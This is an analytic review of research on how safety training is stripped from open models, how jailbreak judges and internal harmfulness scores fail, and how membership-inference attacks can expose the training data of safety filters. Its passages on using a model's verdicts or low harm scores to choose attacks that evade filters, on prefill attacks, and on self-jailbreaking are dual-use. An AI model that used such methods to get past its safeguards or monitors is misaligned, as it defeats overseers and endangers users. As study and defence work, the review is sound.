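People who have a model's weights can remove much of its safety training. In *Behind Harmful Compliance*, Kabir and Tiganj (2026) compared three ways to do this on Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B: reinforcement learning that rewards harmful answers, training on examples of harmful answers, and editing out an internal feature linked to refusal. All three produced models that complied with nearly every harmful request.

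The researchers then asked each model whether the same requests broke a safety policy, how strongly a safe assistant should refuse them, and whether a helpful answer would contain usable harmful guidance. The models altered by reinforcement learning gave almost the same ratings as the originals. Training on harmful examples severely damaged these judgements. Editing out the refusal feature damaged them somewhat in Qwen but hardly at all in Llama.

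A second test asked the models to consider safety before answering. On a harm scale from 1 to 5, this had the following effect.

| Model and alteration | Direct request | After considering safety |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reinforcement learning | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Llama, reinforcement learning | 5.0 | 2.7 |
| Qwen, harmful examples | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| Llama, harmful examples | 4.9 | 2.5 |

Kabir and Tiganj call the change in the models trained on harmful examples negligible. That is fair for Qwen, but Llama's score fell by 2.4 points, slightly more than it fell after reinforcement learning. The evidence that a model is easier to restrain if its judgement survives training therefore comes mainly from Qwen.

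Training on harmful examples also damaged the models' general abilities. Llama's score on a school mathematics test fell from 77% to 2%, so its poor safety judgements may be part of a wider decline. The researchers did not repeat the training runs, and they used different training settings for the two methods. Still, the reinforcement-learning results show that a model can keep rating requests as harmful after it has almost stopped refusing them.

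### Mistakes that a model shares with its judge

A judge can fail by favouring its own answers or by making the same mistakes as the model it checks. Favouritism seems fairly small in safety tests. *CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark on child safety, found that judges were modestly lenient towards models from their own family. In Li and colleagues' tests, a panel of models judged the agents. Including each model's verdicts on itself would have changed only 6 of 318 final classifications, though the panel used the median score, which limits any one judge's influence.

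Mistakes that the judge shares with the judged model are harder to avoid. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges marked wrong answers as correct when they would have made the same mistake. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. Similarity is greatest when the same model fills both roles.

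A judge from another company may help less than expected. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine judges on a task unrelated to safety and found that their errors overlapped so much that the panel was worth about two independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with an expected total of less than one if their errors had been unrelated. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that errors were correlated even between language models and another kind of automated judge. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that a check based on agreement can't detect shared errors that are consistent with one another, because they produce no contradiction.

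### What is a free verdict worth to an attacker?

Ding and colleagues' results imply that if Qwen 2.5 7B's own refusals were its only safeguard, an attacker would gain almost nothing by asking the model whether each request is harmful before sending it. The model withstood 6% of the disguised requests it judged harmful and 14% of those it judged harmless. An attacker who discarded every request the model judged harmful would lose 85% of those that would have worked.

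The mutual information between Qwen's verdict on these requests and whether the attack fails is about 0.006 bits. Llama 3.1 8B withstood 60% of the requests it judged harmful and 38% of the others, which gives 0.03 bits, about as much information as a yes/no hint that is right 60% of the time. The figures would probably be higher for a wider range of requests that included plainly harmless ones.

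The attacker could instead ask the model whether it would refuse. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) asked four models to predict whether they would refuse 300 undisguised requests, each in three wordings, then gave them each request again in a fresh conversation. The predictions' accuracy ranged from 80% (Llama 3.1 405B) to 96% (Claude Sonnet 4.5).

Accuracy fell to between 56% and 79% for requests that a model refused in some wordings but not others. These are the cases an attacker would most want to predict. With three wordings per request, always guessing the more common outcome would give about 67% accuracy, which only the two Claude models clearly beat. GPT-5.2 was also fully confident in 80% of its wrong predictions. Kabir and Tiganj's altered Qwen models were even worse at predicting their own refusals, since they generally rated themselves very likely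 to refuse harmful requests.

A model's verdict on a request is much more useful to an attacker when the system acts on it. If a provider uses a model as its own filter, an attacker can preview the filter's decision by asking the model about the request. With an open-weight model, the attacker can do this privately, as with a surrogate, but without having to train one. SAGE and SDGO create a similar problem because they make the model act on its judgement, which makes that judgement a better guide to what the model will do.

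The attacker may not know the provider's exact instructions to the judge, but that may not matter much. When Ding and colleagues had GPT-4o reword the SAGE instructions, the results against two attacks hardly changed.

Consulting a different judge is riskier for the attacker. In one of Brown and colleagues' tests, the added text made the chat model give 57 harmful answers. The Vicuna evaluator, which the researchers had targeted, passed 49 of these answers, while GPT-4 passed only one. Text tailored to one judge may therefore fail against another, even if the two often misjudge the same ordinary requests.

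Judges can also disagree about what is harmful. *MHSafeEval* (2026) compared the judgements of GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on replies from eight models acting as mental-health counsellors. For five of the eight models, the two judges agreed about as often as they would by chance.

High agreement between a judge and the real guard can still mislead an attacker, who needs to find harmful requests that the guard misses. Suppose two judges each miss 10 of 100 harmful requests. If their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on about 82 requests, and a request that the first judge misses has a 10% chance of getting past the second. If they share five mistakes, they agree on 90 requests and the chance rises to 50%. Li and colleagues' judges agreed in pairs on 86.5% to 95.1% of cases, but those figures alone are not enough to work out how many mistakes they shared.

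Researchers have used models' self-assessments to weaken those models' refusals, and *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) found that models can reason their way past their own safeguards after harmless training in reasoning. Zhang and colleagues' text-only attack relied on the target model's comparisons, and its success suggests that a model's relative judgements can help an attacker even where a plain verdict of "harmful" or "safe" predicts little.

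## Do a model's internal harmfulness scores predict which attacks succeed?

Researchers can also read a model's judgement of a request from its internal activations before it responds. Harmfulness scores based on these activations are good at separating harmful requests from harmless ones. Luo and colleagues tested whether such a score could also identify successful attacks. On Llama 3.1 8B, disguised harmful requests that succeeded tended to score lower than those that failed. The score therefore contains information about success, but a filter that blocks high-scoring requests mostly stops attacks that would have failed anyway.

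### A score read from attention

Language models process text with components called attention heads. At each position in the text, a head assigns a weight to each token so far, and these weights add up to 1. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, and their attention patterns differ between harmful and harmless requests.

Earlier detectors usually measured attention at places that depend on the prompt. This makes it hard to compare a plain request with a disguised version, because the disguise changes both the content and where attention is measured. Luo and colleagues instead inserted three artificial tokens, called a probe, at a fixed place in the standing instructions that come before every request, then calculated the score in three steps.

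1. The model processes the whole prompt, including the probe, without writing an answer.
2. For each of 20 selected heads, the researchers record how much attention the last position in the prompt gives to the probe.
3. A small classifier turns these 20 numbers into a score between 0 and 1. The researchers trained it on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 safe prompts.

On new prompts from the same collection, scores of this kind reached an AUROC of 0.985 for harmful intent.

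### The matched test

The main test used 100 harmful and 100 harmless goals from JailbreakBench, a public collection of test requests. Each goal appeared once in plain form and once in one of five disguises, such as a fictional role-play or a claimed research purpose. The harmless goals received the same disguises as the harmful ones, so a disguise alone could not show whether a goal was harmful.

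Llama then answered all the harmful requests without the probe, because the probe might have changed its behaviour. Llama Guard 3, an open safety filter, and Qwen3-14B, a general model, each labelled every answer as harmful or not. The table uses Llama Guard's labels.

| | Plain | Disguised |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that got a harmful answer | 5% | 27% |
| AUROC for harmful intent | 0.936 | 0.803 |
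| AUROC for success, among harmful requests | 0.128 | 0.220 |

Disguise made the harmful requests more dangerous but lowered their harmfulness scores by an average of about 0.22. The scores of harmless requests rose by an average of about 0.03.

Among the disguised harmful requests, the score ranked a successful attack above a failed one in only 22% of pairs, an AUROC of 0.22. The 95% confidence interval is 0.109 to 0.343, well below the 0.5 expected by chance. The result barely changed when the researchers had Llama answer five more times with some randomness.

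The reversal also appears in the plain requests, which suggests that it does not depend on disguise, but this evidence rests on only five successes. The size of the drop in score after disguise was a poor predictor of success (AUROC 0.421). Success was more closely related to how low the disguised request scored.

Part of the reversal comes from differences between the disguises, because two of the five produced 21 of the 27 successes. When the researchers adjusted for the type of disguise, the AUROC rose to 0.333. A longer prompt also leaves less attention for the probe, wherever the probe sits. When they corrected for this and retrained the score, the AUROC was 0.351. The reversal remains after either adjustment, but both results suggest that 0.220 overstates how strongly the model's judgement of the request itself is related to success.

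### What a filter would block

Luo and colleagues turned the score into a filter by choosing thresholds meant to block 5% or 10% of harmless prompts. They checked the actual blocking rates on a separate set of harmless prompts, then applied the filter to the 100 disguised harmful requests.

| | 5% setting | 10% setting |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts blocked | 5.7% | 11.1% |
| Failing attacks blocked | 42.5% | 80.8% |
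| Successful attacks blocked | 14.8% | 29.6% |
| Harmful answers remaining, out of 27 | 23 | 19 |

At both settings, the filter blocked failing attacks almost three times as often as successful ones. At a 1% setting, which would inconvenience honest users less, it blocked nothing.

The filter is still better than none. At the 5% setting it stopped four harmful answers, about 2.6 times as many as random blocking would have stopped while blocking the same share of harmless requests. The success rate of the attacks it let through rose from 27% to 35%, but only because it had blocked so many attacks that would have failed anyway.

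The reversed ranking also explains only some of the filter's failures. Of the successful attacks that passed the filter at the 5% setting, Luo and colleagues attribute 53% to requests that the filter would have missed even without a disguise, 23% to disguise lowering scores in general, and 24% (about five attacks) to the reversed ranking. At the 10% setting, they attribute 53% to the reversed ranking.

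### Why successful attacks may look less harmful

A simple explanation is that Llama refuses requests it recognises as harmful, so the attacks that succeed are mostly those it does not recognise. A score based on the same recognition will rank those attacks low, and a filter built on that score will mostly block requests the model would have refused anyway. The filter and the model miss the same harmful requests, much as a model and its judge can make the same mistakes.

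On this account, the reversal is unsurprising, because the most harmful-looking request need not be the most dangerous one. Luo and colleagues suggest a related mechanism, in which disguising a request weakens the features behind the score and separately changes the processes that determine whether the model complies. They treat this as a hypothesis because their test does not identify the cause.

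What the score measures may also depend on where in the prompt it is read. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared activations at two positions. At the last token of the user's request, activations clustered by whether the request was harmful, while at the end of the prompt, after the formatting tokens that follow the request, they clustered by whether the model would refuse. Luo and colleagues read their score at the end of the prompt, so it may partly measure whether the model is about to refuse, even though they trained it on labels for harm. In that case, low scores would precede compliance partly because they indicate that the model is not about to refuse.

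One of the paper's other measures, the model's tendency to begin its answer with refusal words, gave a result in the same direction, with an AUROC of 0.248 for attack success.

Other experiments support the distinction between harm and refusal.

- Zhao and colleagues altered a model's activations while it processed harmless requests. Pushing them in the direction associated with harm made the model say that the request could cause harm. Pushing them in the direction associated with refusal made it refuse, but generally left its judgement of harm unchanged.
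- Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, removed the refusal direction from the open model OLMo 3. Refusals fell from 25% to zero, while the model's score on moral judgements hardly moved (0.73 against 0.75).

Reblitz-Richardson also found that refusal in OLMo 3 depended on a narrow signal of harm, while refusal in Llama seemed to draw on broader moral content. A relationship between harm scores and refusals in one model family may therefore not hold in another.

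*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that jailbreaks succeed by suppressing either the model's harm signal or its refusal signal, and that different classes of attack do this in different ways. An attack that suppresses the harm signal should lower a harmfulness score, but one that suppresses refusal directly may succeed without lowering it.

### When refusal fades but harm stays visible

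*J-Anchor* (Yang, Zhao and Li, 2026) studies prefill attacks, which leave the request unchanged. The attacker writes the opening of the model's answer, and the model continues from there. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can do this.

The researchers tracked two signals with a tool called the Jacobian lens, which relates a model's activations to words in its vocabulary. The refusal signal measured links to words such as "sorry" and "cannot", and the harm signal measured links to words such as "illegal" and "dangerous". The table covers 383 successful and 189 failed attacks on Llama 3.1 8B. Zero is the average score for harmless requests, and one unit is the standard deviation of those scores.

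| Signal | Outcome | Start of forced opening | End of forced opening | Average while answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Attack succeeded | 1.57 | 0.72 | 0.23 |
| Refusal | Attack failed | 2.16 | 1.66 | 1.58 |
| Harm | Attack succeeded | 1.55 | 1.30 | 1.15 |
| Harm | Attack failed | 1.56 | 1.57 | 1.80 |

In the successful attacks, the refusal signal fell almost to the level for harmless requests, while the harm signal stayed clearly above that level. So the model answered requests that it still represented as harmful.

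The harm signal was the same for successes and failures at the start of the forced opening, so it could not have predicted the outcome there. Just before the opening, it was slightly higher for the attacks that succeeded (3.80 against 3.38). If the values roughly follow a bell curve, this difference gives an AUROC of about 0.63, whereas Luo and colleagues' result was below 0.5. The attacks came from three collections of requests, and differences between them might explain some of the gap. Even so, a low harm score is clearly not a sign of success for all attacks, though it seems to be one for attacks that work by making the request look harmless.

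The refusal signal better separates successful attacks from failed ones, but it is a weaker predictor than the last column of the table suggests. The model is already refusing or complying when the values in that column are measured, so they partly reflect what it is writing.

Restoring the refusal signal gives better evidence that refusal matters. The J-Anchor defence records both signals before the forced opening and strengthens the refusal signal whenever it falls too low. On Llama, this cut the success rate of prefill attacks from 54–65% to at most 3.8% on three sets of requests. The same kind of correction in random directions left the success rate at 49.5% on one of these sets. But on Gemma 4, random corrections worked almost as well as the real ones, so the effect was not always specific to refusal.

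### Does the reversal hold for other models and attacks?

Luo and colleagues calculated the score separately from three models and tested how well each version predicted attack success on each model. The table gives the AUROCs for the same 100 disguised harmful requests.

| Score read from | Success on Llama | Success on Mistral | Success on Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.220 | 0.491 | 0.163 |
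| Mistral | 0.292 | 0.470 | 0.190 |
| Qwen | 0.172 | 0.386 | 0.078 |
| Share of requests that succeeded | 27% | 70% | 10% |

The reversal is clear for attacks on Llama and Qwen, though only ten attacks on Qwen succeeded. For Mistral, none of the three results clearly differs from guessing. Mistral answered 68% of the harmful requests even when they weren't disguised, so there was little refusal behaviour for a score to predict.

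One model's scores also predicted which attacks would succeed against another. Attacks that Qwen scored as less harmful were more likely to succeed against Llama, and this relationship was at least as strong as the one for Llama's own scores. This suggests that the models fail to detect some of the same things, and it means that one model can provide information about another's weaknesses.

The results for seven published attack methods were mixed. On Llama, the reversal was strong for GCG and AutoDAN, which search for attack text automatically, with AUROCs between 0.19 and 0.26 under both judges. For PAIR and an attack that fills the prompt with many examples, the AUROCs were between 0.43 and 0.49, close to guessing. The paper's claim that the reversal "persists across three target models, seven attack families, and two independent judges" is therefore too broad. No AUROC was clearly above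 0.5, but the tests shared so many requests that the researchers estimate they were equivalent to only about 2.5 independent tests.

Llama Guard, a separate filter, did not show the same reversal when it judged the requests instead of the answers. Its AUROC for success was 0.507 on the disguised requests. On 350 prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of more natural jailbreaks, its AUROC was 0.625, compared with 0.359 for the attention score. The reversal concerns scores read from inside a model, and it may not apply to the separate classifiers that commercial services often use as filters.

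Success also depends on details of the target model that no score based only on the request could capture. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) trained 150 small models to refuse harmful requests and measured how often each failed to refuse each of about 3,200 jailbreak prompts. Two copies of the same base model, given the same safety training in a different order, had failure rates that correlated at 0.984. The correlation fell to 0.811 when the base models had the same training data but different random starting points and data orders. The most effective of 91 attack templates was the same for both models in only 27% of these pairs.

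Still, the prompts that most often worked on one model worked about 93% as often on another model with the same data. A score from a similar model could therefore help an attacker find promising prompts, but it would be poor at identifying the best one.

### Training a score on outcomes

The activations contain more information about whether an attack will succeed than the harmfulness score captures. Luo and colleagues trained another classifier on the same internal features, using the actual outcomes as labels. It reached an AUROC of 0.930 on disguised requests for goals absent from its training data. When they also withheld one type of disguise from training, it reached 0.875.

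Much of the new classifier's performance could come from learning which disguises work. To test this, the researchers built a baseline that used each disguise's success rate. It scored 0.156 lower than the classifier.

An outcome-trained score would help a defender a lot. At the 5% setting, the harmfulness filter blocked 35 of the 100 disguised harmful requests and let 23 successful attacks through. An outcome-trained score that blocked the same number of requests would have let only about four through.

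The advantage was smaller on WildJailbreak, where the classifier reached 0.725 and a simple model that looked only at the words in each prompt reached 0.651. The researchers trained and tested the classifier on different parts of WildJailbreak, so the 0.725 is not evidence that a classifier trained on JailbreakBench would work there.

Attacks that differ more from the training examples can defeat this method. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) trained similar classifiers on the results of 35 attack methods. The classifiers for Llama 3.1 8B were over 80% accurate on methods in the training data, but on methods left out of it, accuracy often fell below guessing, for Llama and most of the other models tested. Luo and colleagues' five disguises are all fixed templates, which may explain why leaving one out hurt performance so little. A score trained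 on attack outcomes is therefore most useful against attacks the defender has already seen.

The original score is also less accurate on unfamiliar requests, even at detecting harmful intent, which it was trained to do. Its AUROC for intent fell from 0.985 to 0.850 on WildJailbreak, and to about 0.5, or chance, when both harmful and harmless requests were written in simple codes. Thresholds often stopped working while the score still tended to rank harmful prompts above harmless ones. A threshold meant to block 1% of harmless prompts caught only 3% of the harmful ones in WildJailbreak, while one chosen for that collection would have caught 25%.

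### How much depends on the judge

Luo and colleagues did not have humans check their success labels. Qwen3-14B labelled only 14 of Llama Guard's 27 successes as successful, but the harmfulness score's AUROC was still 0.220, so the main reversal on Llama holds with either judge.

Other results depend on which model judges whether an attack succeeded. For an attack called Best-of-N, which tries many random variants of a request, the success rate was 94% when judged by Llama Guard and 26% when judged by Qwen3. The AUROC was 0.35 with Llama Guard and 0.54 with Qwen3, so the reversal disappeared with the second judge. For PAIR, the success rates were 52% and 7%, respectively. Llama Guard is a questionable judge of several of these attacks because it also guided their search for a successful prompt. The researchers excluded a third judge, a substitute for a published grading system, because it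 marked about 30% of outright refusals as successes.

Random labelling errors would pull the AUROC towards 0.5 and make the reversal look weaker than it is. Errors related to the disguise could exaggerate the reversal. For example, if a judge mislabelled harmless role-play as harmful and role-play prompts had low scores, some of the apparent successes among low-scoring prompts would be false.

Such errors can be large. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four judges with the majority verdict of three people on 596 answers. The success rates below follow from the paper's figures for each judge.

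| Judge | Answers counted as successful attacks |
|---|---|
| People | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 53% |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 36% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 3% |

The three general models were small, and Gao did not tune their instructions, so stronger judges may do better. But changing the judge can change which model looks safer. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites an attack that a rule-based judge scored as succeeding 24% of the time on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%.

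Part of the disagreement is about what success means. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a range from any answer that isn't a refusal to one that is correct, complete and usable. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) used 330 answers from GPT-4o mini. None were refusals, but people had judged only 73 to be successful jailbreaks. On this set, about 35% of the successes reported by one widely used judge were false. Judges that broke the decision into smaller questions agreed with people more often.

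Automated judges can also miss successes. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a person found 494 successful attacks in a sample of 618 answers, while the automated labels showed 402. Most of the sample was difficult for the automated grader, so the grader's usual error rate is probably lower. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) found that judges become less accurate when the attack, the model or the data changes. Comparisons across attacks, like those in Luo and colleagues' wider tests, are therefore less reliable than the main result on Llama.

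### What the score could offer an attacker

An attacker can use the score in reverse, by treating the lowest-scoring disguised requests as the most likely to succeed. Ranking the requests this way changes the AUROC from 0.220 to 0.780. At the 10% setting, 33 of the 100 requests passed the filter and 19 of those succeeded. An attacker who sent only these 33 would succeed 58% of the time instead of 27%, but would discard eight attacks that would have worked on an unfiltered model.

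Knowing whether a request scores above or below that threshold provides about 0.16 bits of information about whether it will succeed. In Ding and colleagues' test, which used a different attack, Llama's stated verdict provided about 0.03 bits. If a service uses the same score as its filter, a low-scoring request is more likely both to pass the filter and to work.

But Luo and colleagues tested only whether the score predicts which attacks succeed, and never used it to guide an attack. Each goal was disguised in only one way, so their ranking compares requests with different goals. An attacker usually has one goal and wants to know which wording will achieve it. Rewriting a request to lower its score might also remove the harmful part.

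The score is also less useful because calculating it requires the model's weights. An attacker who has the weights can run the model and see whether the attack works, so a prediction saves little work. They can also change the activations directly, which Kirch and colleagues showed can make a model more compliant.

The score would be most valuable if an attacker could calculate it on an open model and use it against a closed one. The results across Llama and Qwen make this plausible, but all the targets were open models with seven or eight billion parameters. None of these studies tested whether such a score predicts success against a large commercial model with its own filters.

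## Can a safety filter reveal whose conversations trained it?

A filter that recognises distress has to learn from examples, and the most realistic are conversations with people who really were in distress. Membership inference tests whether a given conversation was in the filter's training data. Hughes and colleagues showed that this can work on small filters that return full probabilities, and that the training examples easiest to identify are those that similar filters have the most trouble classifying. But an attacker who tested many conversations would be wrong about most of the ones they identified as training data, and the researchers did not test a deployed filter.

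### Why membership can be sensitive

*Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) gives a medical example of the danger. Suppose a hospital trains a model to choose medicine doses, using the records of patients with a certain disease. Anyone who learns that a person's record was in the training data learns that the person has the disease, even if the record doesn't mention it.

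Each example in a safety filter's training data has a label, so learning that a particular conversation was in the data can reveal that the provider kept it and marked it as a sign of risk. Anthropic runs a small classifier on Claude.ai that looks for possible suicidal thoughts or self-harm and shows the user a banner with sources of help. Anthropic doesn't say in its description of the classifier what data it was trained on. But according to *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*, Anthropic may use consumer chats flagged for safety review to train models for its Safeguards team. This basis for using chats is separate from the user's choice to share them for training.

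### From shadow models to a likelihood ratio

Models often give the correct label a higher probability on training examples than on new ones. A common cause is overfitting, in which a model memorises details of individual examples as well as learning general patterns.

Shokri and colleagues used this difference to infer whether an example was in a model's training data. They trained "shadow models" to imitate the target, using data they controlled, so they knew which examples each shadow model had trained on. They then trained another model to distinguish those examples from others by the shadow models' outputs, and applied it to the target. On Texas hospital records, it was over 70% accurate, where guessing would give 50%.

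A simpler attack labels an example as a member of the training set whenever the target model gives it a high probability. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) show why this fails in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*. On an image classifier, the attack was right about 60% of the time overall. Among the 1% of images it rated most likely to be members, it was right only 48% of the time, because many of them were easy for any model to classify.

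Their own method, the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), allows for how hard each example is.

1. The attacker trains many shadow models, half of them with the example in their training data and half without it.
2. For each one, the attacker records the probability *p* of the correct label and converts it to φ = log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which roughly follows a bell curve.
3. The attacker fits one bell curve to the models that had the example and another to those that did not.
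4. The attacker finds φ for the target and calculates how much more likely that value is under the first curve than under the second. A high ratio suggests membership.

LiRA, using 256 shadow models, identified 8.4% of the training examples for one image classifier and 1.4% for a small language model at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Carlini and colleagues judge attacks at such low rates because an attack that reliably exposes a few people is a worse breach of privacy than one that does slightly better than guessing for everybody. They argue that the false-positive rates of 3% to 40% used in earlier research are too high to be meaningful in practice.

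### Why the hard cases leak most

Hughes and colleagues use a cheaper version of LiRA with a single reference filter, which had none of the target's members in its training data. The score for a conversation *x* with label *y* is

*s*(*x*,*y*) = log *f*ₜₐᵣ₉ₑₜ(*x*)ᵧ − log *f*ᵣₑ𝒻(*x*)ᵧ,

where each *f* is the probability that a filter gives to the correct label. A high score suggests membership.

Suppose the target gives the correct label a probability of 0.90 and the reference gives it 0.55. With natural logarithms, the score is 0.49. The reference's prediction is uncertain, so memorisation is a plausible reason for the target's confidence. If the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.98, the score is only 0.01. Both filters are highly confident in the correct label, and the target would probably have labelled the conversation correctly without training on it.

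The score cannot exceed −log *f*ᵣₑ𝒻, because no probability is above 1. That ceiling is 0.02 when the reference gives a probability of 0.98, 0.60 when it gives 0.55, and 3.9 when it gives 0.02. An easy example therefore cannot score much above zero, even if it was in the training data.

Part of this contrast comes from the simpler formula. On the φ scale that Carlini and colleagues use, the difference between target and reference is 2.0 in the first case and 0.7 in the second, a ratio of about 3 instead of nearly 50. The full attack might therefore extract more information from easy examples than this version does, and gain less from concentrating on hard ones.

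To find the hard examples, Hughes and colleagues trained a third filter on separate data. For each label, they kept the 20 candidates, out of hundreds or thousands, to which this filter gave the lowest probability of being correctly labelled. They call this boundary-targeted selection, but the name is imprecise. A conversation is on the third filter's boundary at a probability of 0.5 and well over on the wrong side at 0.02. Because they kept so few candidates, the selection probably favoured conversations that the third filter got badly wrong.

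Contested labels may produce many such cases. For example, one of the datasets includes a request for help finding a chief executive's phone number and address, and labels it safe. A filter that wasn't trained on this request might well call it unsafe, so a confident "safe" would suggest that the request was in the training data.

### Four kinds of filter

The researchers built filters from four open models: three Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Gemma 3 with 12 billion. They trained each model in two ways: full fine-tuning, which adjusts all of its weights, and LoRA, which adds a small set of new weights and adjusts only those. The filters covered four kinds of input.

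- **Single-turn** filters judge one request at a time. The data came from BeaverTails, a public collection of safe and unsafe requests.
- **Multi-turn** filters judge a whole conversation. The unsafe examples were jailbreak attempts and toxic dialogues from X-Guard-Train, and the safe ones came from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations.
- **Multi-conversation** filters judge several conversations with the same person, to detect lasting distress. The unsafe examples came from ESConv, in which crowd workers sought emotional support, and from a set of psychotherapy transcripts. The safe examples again came from WildChat.
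- **Pooled** filters handle all three kinds of input.

The training sets were small, from 800 examples for a multi-conversation filter to 5,000 for a pooled one. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that filters trained on far more data may memorise differently. They also say their multi-turn and multi-conversation data is synthetic. The safe and unsafe examples in the third group came from different sources, so a filter could partly separate them by style instead of by signs of distress.

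### What the attack recovered

According to the abstract, an attacker can recover 19% of the conversations that a filter flagged as showing distress, at a 5% false-positive rate, which is 3.5 times as many as with the best existing methods alone. The paper's results make this comparison hard to interpret. The table shows results for LiRA without boundary selection, on filters built from the 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

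| Filter | AUROC, LoRA | Members found, LoRA | AUROC, full fine-tuning | Members found, full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-turn | 0.663 | 17.0% | 0.869 | 49.1% |
| Multi-turn | 0.590 | 12.7% | 0.514 | 3.4% |
| Multi-conversation | 0.659 | 18.9% | 0.571 | 11.8% |
| Pooled | 0.621 | 14.0% | 0.729 | 28.7% |

(The shares found are at a 5% false-positive rate, at which guessing would find 5%.)

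Without selecting hard cases, LiRA found 18.9% of the members of a multi-conversation filter's training set. Dividing 19% by 3.5 gives 5.4%, which is close to guessing and about what the simple probability attack achieved in another test in the paper. The "3.5 times" figure may therefore compare LiRA with that weak attack rather than boundary selection with LiRA.

The AUROC results, with members as the positive cases, are clearer evidence that selection helps. The next table shows how much boundary selection added.

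| Training method and label | Gain across models | Gain for pooled filters |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, safe | 0.12 to 0.16 | 0.04 to 0.16 |
| LoRA, unsafe | 0.04 to 0.08 | 0.02 to 0.06 |
| Full fine-tuning, safe | 0.02 to 0.13 | up to 0.22 |
| Full fine-tuning, unsafe | 0.08 to 0.18 | up to 0.15 |

For unsafe multi-conversation examples, the AUROC rose above 0.75. When the researchers sorted single examples by difficulty, the hardest tenth leaked most in all four models. Topics that call for subjective judgement also tended to leak more. The AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.73 for "controversial topics", but generally closer to the 0.5 expected from guessing for requests about financial crime or drug abuse.

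In an experiment on depression screening, filters learned to distinguish real posts in a Reddit forum on depression from those in forums on other conditions. LiRA alone had an AUROC of 0.606 for the smaller of two Llama models and 0.652 for the larger, and boundary selection raised both to 0.867. At a 5% false-positive rate, the share of members found rose from 14.0% for the smaller model and 16.5% for the larger to 37.5% for both.

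The 37.5% is a share of the selected members, not of all the training data. With 20 members selected per label, it amounts to about 15 of the 2,000 posts that trained the filter. The sample is also too small to measure low false-positive rates. Among 40 non-members, a 5% rate is two false positives, and a 1% rate can't be distinguished from zero.

The experiments also favour the attacker, because the reference filter had trained on every non-member. The researchers trained filters in pairs, A and B, on separate data. To attack A, they used B as the reference, and took the members from A's training data and the non-members from B's. Suppose A gives 0.55 to a conversation it did not train on, while B has memorised it and gives 0.90. The score is −0.49. It would be near zero if B had not trained on the conversation either. This could roughly double the gap between members and non-members, and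 a real attacker would not normally have such a reference.

An attacker with more resources might also do better by using more reference filters. Hughes and colleagues used only one, while Carlini and colleagues used 256 shadow models.

### What 19% means in practice

The 5% false-positive rate is the share of non-members that the attack wrongly names as members, so the number of false alarms depends on how many non-members the attacker tests. Hughes and colleagues mistakenly explain it as the share of flagged candidates that are false alarms, which would mean that 95% of the people the attack named were real members. The table shows what happens when an attacker tests 10,000 conversations.

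| Members among the candidates | Members named | Non-members named | Correct share of those named |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 950 | 250 | 79% |
| 10% | 190 | 450 | 30% |
| 1% | 19 | 495 | 3.7% |

The experiments used equal numbers of members and non-members, as in the first row. An attacker with a large collection of leaked or scraped conversations would probably be nearer the last row. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Even if all those users were in a filter's training data, an attack on randomly chosen users would be correct for about 0.6% of the people it named as members.

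When the attack flags a conversation as a member, the odds that it is one still rise by a factor of 3.8, the ratio of the 19% true-positive rate to the 5% false-positive rate. This matters most when the attacker already suspects a particular person. If the odds start out even, the result provides about 0.035 bits of information on average, slightly more than a yes/no hint that is right 60% of the time.

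Even the 79% assumes that the attacker can set the threshold correctly. Hughes and colleagues measured the 5% rate on examples whose membership they knew, but an outsider would have to estimate the threshold from other models. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel and colleagues (2026) tested LiRA with thresholds estimated from other models, using images, traffic signs and shopping records. The actual false-positive rates missed their targets. When 10% or fewer of the candidates were members, the share of examples identified as members that really were members often fell from nearly perfect to much lower.

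Jebreel and colleagues also found that repeated training runs produced very different lists of exposed examples at extremely low false-positive rates, although the overall ranking was more stable. Models trained with standard precautions against overfitting leaked much less, and starting from a model already trained on other data reduced leakage further. Safety filters built on language models also start from an already trained model, as did the filters that Hughes and colleagues attacked. But Jebreel and colleagues did not test text, so it is uncertain how large these effects would be for a safety filter.

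### What the attacker must already have

The attack requires the filter's full probabilities, a good reference filter and the text of the conversation. Not every service provides the probabilities. On Claude.ai, for example, a user who triggers the self-harm classifier sees only a banner.

Hughes and colleagues suggest that an attacker could use Llama Guard or ShieldGemma as the reference model, but they did not test this. Their own reference models had the same architecture and settings as the target and were trained on the same kind of data. A public filter may follow a different policy and score conversations differently for reasons unrelated to whether the target was trained on them.

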